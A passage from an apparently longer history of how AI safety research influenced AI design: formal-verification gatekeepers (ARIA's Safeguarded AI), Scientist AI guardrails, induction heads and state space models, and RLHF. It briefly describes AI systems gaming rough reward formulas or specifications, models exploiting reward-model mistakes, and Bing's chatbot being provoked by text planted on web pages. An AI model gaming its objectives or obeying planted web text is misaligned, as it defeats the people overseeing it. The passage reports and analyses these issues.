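3. Developers train the network in a way that makes it easier to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the network will meet the specification in the modelled world, and a simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.

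Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its main advantage over ordinary testing is that a proof covers every situation the model of the world allows, even if there are infinitely many. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, and users will soon put a system in ones the testers didn't try.

The proof does not have to follow the network's reasoning. If the height of a ball rolling in a bowl never increases, the ball cannot go over the rim, whatever path it takes. Engineers can look for a quantity in a power grid that works like the ball's height and show that the network's actions never push it too high. Finding such a quantity can be extremely difficult, but checking one is much easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann therefore proposes using AI systems to find the quantity and a small program that people have good reason to trust to check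 it.

Dalrymple expected verified AI to do better than existing systems in narrow fields. He wanted at least one demonstration, perhaps in managing supply chains or clinical trials, that improved both performance and robustness and would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. He was much less optimistic about how it would compare across AI as a whole. He argued that developers could have a rational reason to cooperate if the safe approach took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In his example of a successful outcome, the figures were 10 years and 20 percent.

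Even in that case, developers would give up four-fifths of the value for a decade, an enormous alignment tax that nobody would accept just to get a better product. Dalrymple's plan relied on developers fearing the alternative enough to restrain themselves collectively, so only its narrow applications were examples of the advantage that the institute had predicted.

ARIA then cancelled the part of the programme that would have tested the narrow claim most directly. In it, researchers were to train a controller for a complex system, prove limits on its risk, and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without such proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple stopped the competition shortly before applications closed because AI companies' ordinary models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many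 of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved its £18 million to the programme's software tools for modelling and proof.

The tools may appeal to AI companies mainly as a way to train their next models, which has little to do with gatekeepers. Companies want difficult training tasks, and a proof checker can mark the answers. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the underlying problem, but it cannot easily do this when a proof checker requires a proof covering every case. ARIA plans to make the tools freely available, partly so that companies can use them this way. Gooen and Shovelain would call this leakage, though here it is deliberate. A company could train a stronger model with the tools and never put that model behind a gatekeeper.

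Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, thinks a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. A possible early test is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This work could be very valuable, but it protects other systems from AI and does not change the AI's own architecture.

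Ammann's most ambitious hope involves rivals adopting a theory. She compares the programme with Edgar Codd's 1970 mathematical model of databases, on which others built an industry. Codd's model is a better precedent than seL4 for widespread adoption, because it made databases easier to use for people who had no interest in the mathematics. Safeguarded AI has yet to produce anything similar. It is due to finish at the end of 2027, and in 2026 ARIA was still inviting proposals for a few projects on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

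### Scientist AI and Safe Superintelligence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed making AI safe by building a system, Scientist AI, that would only predict what will happen. AIXI also uses its predictions to plan how to earn the most reward. Bengio and his colleagues described Scientist AI in a February 2025 paper, and that June he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to develop it.

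One part of a Scientist AI would generate theories to explain what it observed. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories against one another, and report how uncertain it was. Neither part would pursue a goal in the world. Large neural networks would do the calculation, approximating Bayes' rule as closely as possible. Bengio's group argued that more computing power would bring the networks closer to Bayes' rule, making the system both safer and more accurate.

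If this is right, the design has a selling point for AI companies, which already spend most of their money on computing power. But customers increasingly want AI agents that carry out tasks, and a Scientist AI is meant not to do that. Bengio proposed using it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. That would make it an addition to someone else's AI, much like the strap-on safety that the institute dismissed. A developer could also turn a very good predictor into an agent by connecting it to a planner. The 2025 paper was a research plan, so it could not show that the design would perform as well as ordinary networks.

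Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., a more openly commercial venture, in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that their first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product for sale.

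The company did not publish a design, so its early history provides no evidence about any particular architecture. Its valuation shows that a promise of safety doesn't necessarily deter investors, though they may have been paying for Sutskever's record of making AI more capable. The company had planned to release nothing before superintelligence, but in November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do.

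### Cheap proofs and the problem of what to prove

For most of this period, the effort formal proof required was reason enough not to use it. The original proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and contained more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about 100 times the work. Engineers can reduce the work by dividing a system into modules, but only if the modules are fairly independent.

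AI is removing this obstacle quickly. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many formalised in Lean, and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. People do not have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. If AI systems can write such proofs for software, seL4's guarantees could become practical for much larger programs.

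But someone still has to decide what to prove. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was a precise mathematical statement long before anyone could prove it. Nobody has written an equally precise statement that an AGI will not harm people. Heiser points out that even for a small kernel, no proof can establish that a specification has every property its users expect, because their expectations are informal. The seL4 proofs also depend on the hardware working correctly, and do not yet rule out leaks of secret information through the timing of the computer's operations.

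These gaps become more serious when a capable AI searches for ways to satisfy the specification. A specification for a power grid might limit the risk of blackouts but not mention cost or pollution. A controller could meet it by running every power station at all times, and the proof that it was safe would be valid. Somebody would notice this mistake, but an omission in a specification for an AI that runs a laboratory or negotiates contracts could be much harder to find, because the model of the world would have to include how people might react.

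Ammann recognises the difficulty, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit. Her programme is developing tools that would search for hidden assumptions and show users the unexpected cases that a specification allows. It would also have systems check, while they run, whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. These tools and checks should work well for firewalls, because engineers can describe in some detail what a firewall is for. They will be less reliable where people disagree about what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable, and the programme treats those disagreements as a research problem too.

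AI companies' models now write proofs faster than MIRI's theorists could, so for now the developers with the strongest trained networks are also the best placed to use formal methods.

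## Interpretability findings that fed new architectures

Safety research has come closest to changing the basic design of other developers' AI through Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads, which was based on experiments on trained networks. Researchers elsewhere drew on the study to design new architectures, which they hoped would run faster than the standard one.

### How a transformer copies a pattern

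The standard architecture for language models is the transformer, which reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its central component is attention. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and blends their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. A unit that does this is called an attention head, and a large model has many in each layer.

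Attention makes it easy to retrieve something from far back in a text, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million token pairings, and a text ten times as long has 100 million.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a pair of attention heads that work together to continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained "A B" and A appears again, the model predicts B, even when A and B are random tokens. The first head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called the induction head, finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies that token as the prediction. For example, after "Mrs Dursley", a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely, which misleads the model if the text goes on to introduce a Mrs Potter.

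Olsson and colleagues did this work for safety reasons. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would let people fix its safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models. They also thought that a model that learns from its context is harder to predict after a long text. Dario Amodei, a co-author, had asked Yudkowsky in 2013 how deep into a system's design the concern for safety has to reach.

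The evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 trials in which the researchers switched off a single head. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if the mechanism needs one head to build on another.

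Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to test their explanation. They mixed each token's key with the previous token's key, so that a single layer could perform the function of both heads. One-layer models then learned from context too, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all learning from context, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

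Later work extended the removal test to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

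Formal theory came three years after the experiments. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a simplified transformer learns a minimal in-context learning task, its parameters stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, had planned to develop the theory before building the machine.

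### Why older state space models failed at recall

A state space model avoids attention's growing cost by carrying a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. It follows two equations:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at step i, x_i is the memory and y_i is the output. The first equation updates the memory and the second reads from it. Training determines the values of A, B, C and D.

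Suppose the memory is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0. The inputs 8, 0 and 4 turn the memory into 8, then 4, then 6. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But the inputs 0, 0 and 6 would also produce a memory of 6. A bigger memory keeps more detail, but the same update applies to every token, so the layer cannot store one token and ignore another.

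Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, set out to discover why such models were worse than transformers at language. They tested small networks on two toy tasks, citing the argument by Olsson and colleagues that abilities of this kind account for most of a transformer's learning from context. One task is associative recall. The network reads a string such as

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

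and has to answer 2, because 2 followed a earlier. The pairings change from string to string, so the network cannot memorise them in training. In the other task, it has to recall which token followed a special marker.

| Two-layer network | Associative recall | Recall after a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 5% |
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 78% | 7% |
| S4D (older design) | 86% | 36% |
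| H3 (new design) | 99.8% | 100% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

The older designs look respectable at associative recall partly because the test strings were short and used only ten symbols. *H3*, a 2023 blog post by Fu, Dao and colleagues about the new design, gives scores for strings twice as long with twice as many symbols. On these, S4D fell to 20 percent and Gated State Spaces to 27 percent, while H3 still scored 99 percent.

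### How H3 repaired the fault

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens in different places. H3 supplies them with two memories and some multiplication. The shift memory holds the latest tokens in order, and each new token pushes the others along by one place. The diagonal memory can hold information for the rest of the text. From each token the layer computes three signals, Q, K and V, much as attention does, and combines them as

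output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

The multiplications act as gates. The table below shows how the part of the layer that handles the key a processes a shorter string. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0.

| Token | Was the previous token a? | Diagonal memory | Is this token a? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | empty | yes | nothing |
| 2 | yes | 2 | no | nothing |
| c | no | 2 | no | nothing |
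| 4 | no | 2 | no | nothing |
| a | no | 2 | yes | 2 |

The first gate lets 2 into the diagonal memory because *a* came just before it, and keeps 4 out. The second gate releases the stored 2 when *a* appears again. This mechanism closely resembles the pair of heads in a transformer, except that the shift memory replaces the head that records the previous token.

The layer's computation grows roughly as N log N for a text of N tokens. For 1,024 tokens, N² is about a million and N log₂ N is about 10,000. The actual speedup is smaller than that ratio because graphics chips run attention very efficiently. Fu and colleagues therefore also wrote FlashConv, a faster way of running state space models on those chips. FlashConv was critical for training their largest models, but it was an engineering advance unrelated to induction heads.

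They then trained 125-million-parameter models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

| Design | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
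| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat it by one point of perplexity. At 2.7 billion parameters, an H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large public collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

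The table also gives the best reason not to credit interpretability too much for the hybrid. Gated State Spaces did badly on both toy tasks, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The attention layers can presumably handle recall, so a change designed to improve recall adds little once they are present.

### From H3 to Mamba

Two months after H3, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalised the design. Hyena alternates multiplication with filters as long as the text, and designers can repeat the pair as often as they like. Poli and colleagues compared candidate designs on recall and other tasks that they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They wanted an alternative to attention that needed less computation because they thought attention used only a small part of its capacity, and they cited the induction-head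 paper as evidence. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation in training. At 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times as fast as attention. Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI two years later, co-wrote the paper.

Tri Dao, who had worked on both designs, went on to develop Mamba with Albert Gu. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that earlier state space models were weak at language because they updated their memory in the same way for every token. In Mamba the update depends on the token. For a memory of one number, a simplified version of the rule is

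new memory = e^(−Δ) × old memory + (1 − e^(−Δ)) × input

where the network computes Δ from the current token. If Δ is 0.01, the memory keeps 99 percent of its old content and almost ignores the token. If Δ is 5, the token replaces more than 99 percent of the old content. The network can therefore skip filler and store what matters.

Gu and Dao took the idea from two toy tasks, one of which they named "induction heads" after the Anthropic discovery. Mamba solved both, even in sequences of more than a million tokens. On ordinary language, a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

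The million-token result comes from a task that requires Mamba to remember very little, so it does not show that Mamba can remember a million tokens. If Mamba has to repeat a long enough text, the text will not fit in its fixed-size memory. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) works out how the memory and the width of the network's representation of each token have to grow with the number of different symbols.

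By 2024 associative recall had become a standard test for new designs. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) introduced Mamba-2, which did well on a version with many pairs to remember, while the original Mamba did poorly even with a memory of the same size. Members of the Stanford group that developed H3 used recall to guide the design of Based, which combines short convolutions (weighted blends of a few neighbouring tokens) with linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation by keeping running totals.

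### How the new designs recall

These designers mostly judged their architectures by how often they gave the right answer. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) also examined how the networks produced their answers. They trained small versions of seven designs to recall one of 32 pairs of symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. The widest transformers gave the correct answer a probability of 100 percent. Based gave it about 98 percent, Mamba 90 percent, DeltaNet (another linear-attention design) 85 percent, Hyena 30 percent and H3 1 percent.

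So H3 failed at a larger version of the task that Fu and colleagues had designed it to solve. They had proved that suitable settings exist for a toy language with four keys, but their construction gives each key its own part of the layer, and a narrow network has too few parts for thousands of keys. Success on a small test was a poor predictor of success on a larger one, which is a weakness of designing architectures around toy tasks.

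To trace the mechanism, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in a string so that the network could no longer find the answer, then restored the network's original internal signal at one position at a time. In transformers and in Based, restoring the signal at the value's position recovered the answer, so these networks had stored the key alongside its value, as an induction head requires. In Mamba, restoring it recovered the answer only at the final query, which suggested a different, single-layer method.

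Further tests located the pairing in Mamba's short convolution, which blends each token with the three before it. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, or shortened it to cover only the current token, Mamba could not learn the task, but it could when the convolution covered two tokens. In most of the networks that learned the task, the convolution carried information about a key and its value to the next key in the string. The state space part, with the selective memory that Gu and Dao had emphasised, only retrieved the result.

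This finding strengthens the link with the 2022 work. A blend of two neighbouring tokens does the same job as the mixed keys that let one-layer transformers learn from context. Gu and Dao also describe H3's shift memory as a standard local convolution. So the component Mamba needs for this kind of recall is close to the one Fu and colleagues added after reading about induction heads. A short convolution is not enough by itself, though, because Hyena has one too.

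The result also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues built a second test in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, such as asking who ate the chicken after "John had chicken and Mary had pork". Mamba matched or beat every other design on this test. It could also learn the task without short convolutions, though less well. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before it starts to continue repeated patterns.

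### Hybrid models and the 2023 forecast

In 2023 Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that advances of this kind were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. Chan pointed out that almost none of the extra structure researchers build into networks survives as models grow, and cited Sutton's bitter lesson. Chan thought Mamba's appearance that December substantially weakened their forecast.

Later releases weakened it further. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) uses attention in only a quarter of its layers and a refined form of DeltaNet in the others. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released the following month, also uses attention in a quarter of its layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which began to appear in December 2025, combine Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers.

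These models have tens of billions of parameters, so developers no longer drop such designs when they scale up. It is harder to tell whether the designs have improved the best models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of theirs. All three hybrids keep some attention, which suggests that their developers still found it useful for exact recall from long texts.

Only Nemotron descends fairly directly from H3, through Mamba. DeltaNet combines linear attention with an error-correction rule from around 1960, and its developers could have come up with it without knowing about induction heads. The success of hybrids is therefore better evidence for the value of efficient memory layers in general than for the value of interpretability.

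### How much credit interpretability deserves

Chan regarded this line of work as the strongest evidence that interpretability speeds up AI, but still thought interpretability deserved only a small share of the credit. Researchers had studied how networks perform toy tasks long before 2022, and Gu and Dao did not use the Anthropic paper's measure of induction. The dates support Chan. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to papers on recurrent networks from 2014 and 2016, and Fu and colleagues credit the task to one of the 2016 papers. H3's other ingredients also came from earlier work. State space models came from control theory, and Fu and colleagues took the multiplication from linear attention.

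Fu and colleagues, who designed H3, gave interpretability more credit, writing that research into how transformers work had "informed the design of H3" and their choice of tasks. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Nanda, a co-author of the induction-head paper, cited induction heads as an example of interpretability research directly affecting capabilities. Christopher Potts, a co-author of the 2025 comparison, goes further in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, claiming that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and Based.

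Designers know what inspired them, but they cannot know what they would have built without it, and acknowledging an influence takes little effort. Still, Chan's point about old toy tasks leaves out why designers might choose associative recall from the many possible tests. Olsson and colleagues gave them a reason to believe that it measured an ability real language models depend on, and described a two-step mechanism that a new layer could imitate. That probably saved the designers of H3 some searching, but it is a much smaller contribution than the institute's staff had in mind when they spoke of design decisions that other builders could simply adopt.

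Potts cites an older example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. So interpretability can improve designs even when nobody involved is working on safety. The designers of H3, Hyena and Mamba wanted faster models that could handle longer texts, not safer ones, and they tested for speed, recall and accuracy. Potts is hopeful about interpretability's long-term value for safety, but in August 2025 he could not name a safety success comparable to the better architectures. He attributed most progress in safety to testing how models behave, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well.

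## Training from human feedback: a safety method that every developer adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread much more widely than any interpretability finding. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly because they worried about AI that pursues the wrong objective. By 2023, rival companies were using it to turn raw language models into chatbots for the public.

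### Asking people to compare

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to maximize a numerical reward calculated by a program. This works well for a video game with a score, but badly for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well these tasks are done. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that an AI trained on a rough formula will often score highly without doing what its designers wanted. They connected this to the wider worry that AI systems' objectives will not match human values, and thought it would be a significant step if people could communicate their real goals. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg were among the six authors, so two competing companies had the method from the start.

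The Singularity Institute had hoped for a formal description of human values. Christiano thought it would be simpler to have people judge an AI's actions and to train the AI to do what they judged good. He expected the basic version to fail eventually, because people cannot always tell whether an action will turn out well, and an AI might behave well only until it could do irreversible harm. He wanted to work on remedies, but most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so he first had to show that it could work.

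The 2017 method runs three processes at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world and learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. People watch pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices and supplies the agent's reward.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If two clips score R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

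P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. Equal scores give each clip a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip 73 percent and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the reward model gave to the clip that the person chose. If the model gave a clip 73 percent, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the scores to make large penalties rarer. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the prediction can never exceed 95 percent.

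People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward formula is hard to write by hand. People kept comparing new clips as the agent learned, which stopped it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### From video games to GPT-3

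Christiano tried the idea on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype was not promising enough to scale up. An OpenAI team finished a first working version for language in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it. They called the improved models InstructGPT and trained them in three stages, with the help of about 40 contractors:

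1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings with the preference formula. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

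A reward model is an imperfect copy of the people who trained it. A language model that pursues its scores too hard may find strange answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned by imitation:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, p_new is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and p_old is the probability that the imitation model would give it. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points, and one that has become a million times as likely loses 1.4. Training therefore moves the model away from the imitation model only where the gain in score outweighs the penalty.

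Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They measured how often contractors preferred each model's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter baseline that had learned only by imitation. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better on this test than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

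The prompts came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had not helped train any of the models. But more than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request matters a great deal. Training made the small model much more useful for such work, but it did not make it contain more knowledge than a model a hundred times its size.

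RLHF also lowered the models' performance on standard tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary internet text into the final stage of training. The largest model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the everyday-reasoning test, but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Training the largest InstructGPT took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed, though this leaves out the contractors' work.

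The safety gains were mixed. On tasks where the models should have used only the text they were given, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But during training Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions. When someone asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

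### ChatGPT and the spread to other companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research by a former DeepMind and OpenAI employee, ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project that let language models browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers had joined that project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT already used a question-and-answer format and RLHF, and one team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

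The method reached other companies partly because people who understood it changed jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind and built a chatbot called Sparrow there. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The work on Sparrow contributed to Gemini, now Google's main line of models. Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, founded Anthropic and used RLHF for Claude. In June 2023, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) listed ChatGPT, Sparrow and Claude as the applications that had brought the method to public attention.

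Companies outside this circle also adopted the method. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a reward model for human preferences in the last stage of training R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. For most of R1's training, the reward came from a program that checked whether answers to maths and coding problems were correct. Developers now use such automatic checks heavily, but they still need human preferences, or an AI's imitation of them, for requests that have no single right answer.

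### The dispute over its effect on AI progress

In January 2023 Christiano responded to the criticism that his work on RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer. He argued that others would have developed the method anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He later guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

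Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was his main critic in the comments. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Habryka and Christiano differed less in their estimates than in their arguments. Habryka put total spending on AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending was, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much more damaging race.

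Both ranges estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which comes to at least four to eight weeks. If the true share is a tenth, Christiano's range implies that RLHF's effect was one to three days. The disagreement about RLHF's share therefore matters roughly as much as the disagreement about ChatGPT's total effect, and most of the evidence they discussed concerned the share.

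Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In tests he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One commenter added that text-davinci-002 had been available to programmers for months without causing a sensation, which suggests that ChatGPT's success came from its chat window. But another, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

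Human ratings shaped both models, so the comparison measures only what reinforcement learning adds to another way of using human feedback. It cannot show what OpenAI would have achieved without collecting ratings. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions, including the underlying training data.

Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an earlier Google model did not, even though neither of those had used RLHF. Bing's chatbot also read web pages,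 and users planted text online to provoke it. Ngo treats the absence of RLHF as an established fact, but in 2023 it was an inference from the chatbot's behaviour. The episode supports the narrower point that average scores on ordinary questions can hide the rare, embarrassing failures that worry a large company most.

The InstructGPT results offer a more controlled test. The fairer comparison is between InstructGPT and the imitation baseline, which it beat about 73 percent of the time. Ngo instead cites the 1.3-billion-parameter model's win over the larger GPT-3 to argue against Christiano, believing that GPT-3 had learned from demonstrations. That version had not, so the result combines the gains from imitation and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also report that imitation alone greatly improved on GPT-3. So RLHF had a clear advantage over imitation in 2022, larger than "nearly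 as well" suggests, but imitation would still have given OpenAI a usable assistant.

Whether others would have developed RLHF anyway is harder to settle. Christiano and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences, going back to at least 2006, and say their own contribution was making the approach work with modern deep learning. The idea was already in circulation, which supports Christiano. But he remembers his colleagues being sceptical, and Hassabis expected RLHF to fail, which suggests that few people were about to try it on a large scale. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done it regardless. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives too, and that an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle would impress him more.

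Commercial pressure would very probably have produced something like RLHF within a few years, since companies with powerful models that were hard to control had good reason to look for a solution. Safety researchers made it happen sooner. When a commenter argued that the work must have been neutral because it was inevitable, Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. He meant that earlier RLHF allowed earlier work on its flaws, but the same reasoning applies to the products built with it, which also came sooner.

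Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have come in a more sudden burst. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up almost every ingredient of AI, which leaves nothing to slow it down later. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they struggle to check, replied under Ngo's post that it is basically inevitable for alignment progress to speed up commercial use, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. If he is right, safety researchers cannot easily choose work that helps with present-day models without affecting their market value.

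### Scaling, constitutions and checked reasoning

Three other lines of work moved from safety research into general AI development, the largest of which was making language models bigger. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei said that OpenAI scaled up its models because the early ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah, another founder, added that the scaling research belonged to a safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, whose members thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously.

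The founders gave this account years later, when they had good reason to present their past work as safety research. But Amodei had told the journalist Karen Hao much the same in 2019, saying he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Ngo, Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, and Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. The strategy built on work done for ordinary research reasons rather than for safety, namely the transformer, which Google researchers invented, and OpenAI's GPT series, which Alec Radford began.

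The team's 2020 paper on scaling laws described how a language model's errors fall predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. DeepMind had paid little attention to the first GPT models until Irving arrived and warned that it was falling behind. In 2020 he helped start its first large language model, Gopher. Scaling has since become the industry's main strategy, and five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Making a model bigger does not by itself make it safer, so rivals adopted a by-product of the safety team's plans, and they needed no safety motive to do so.

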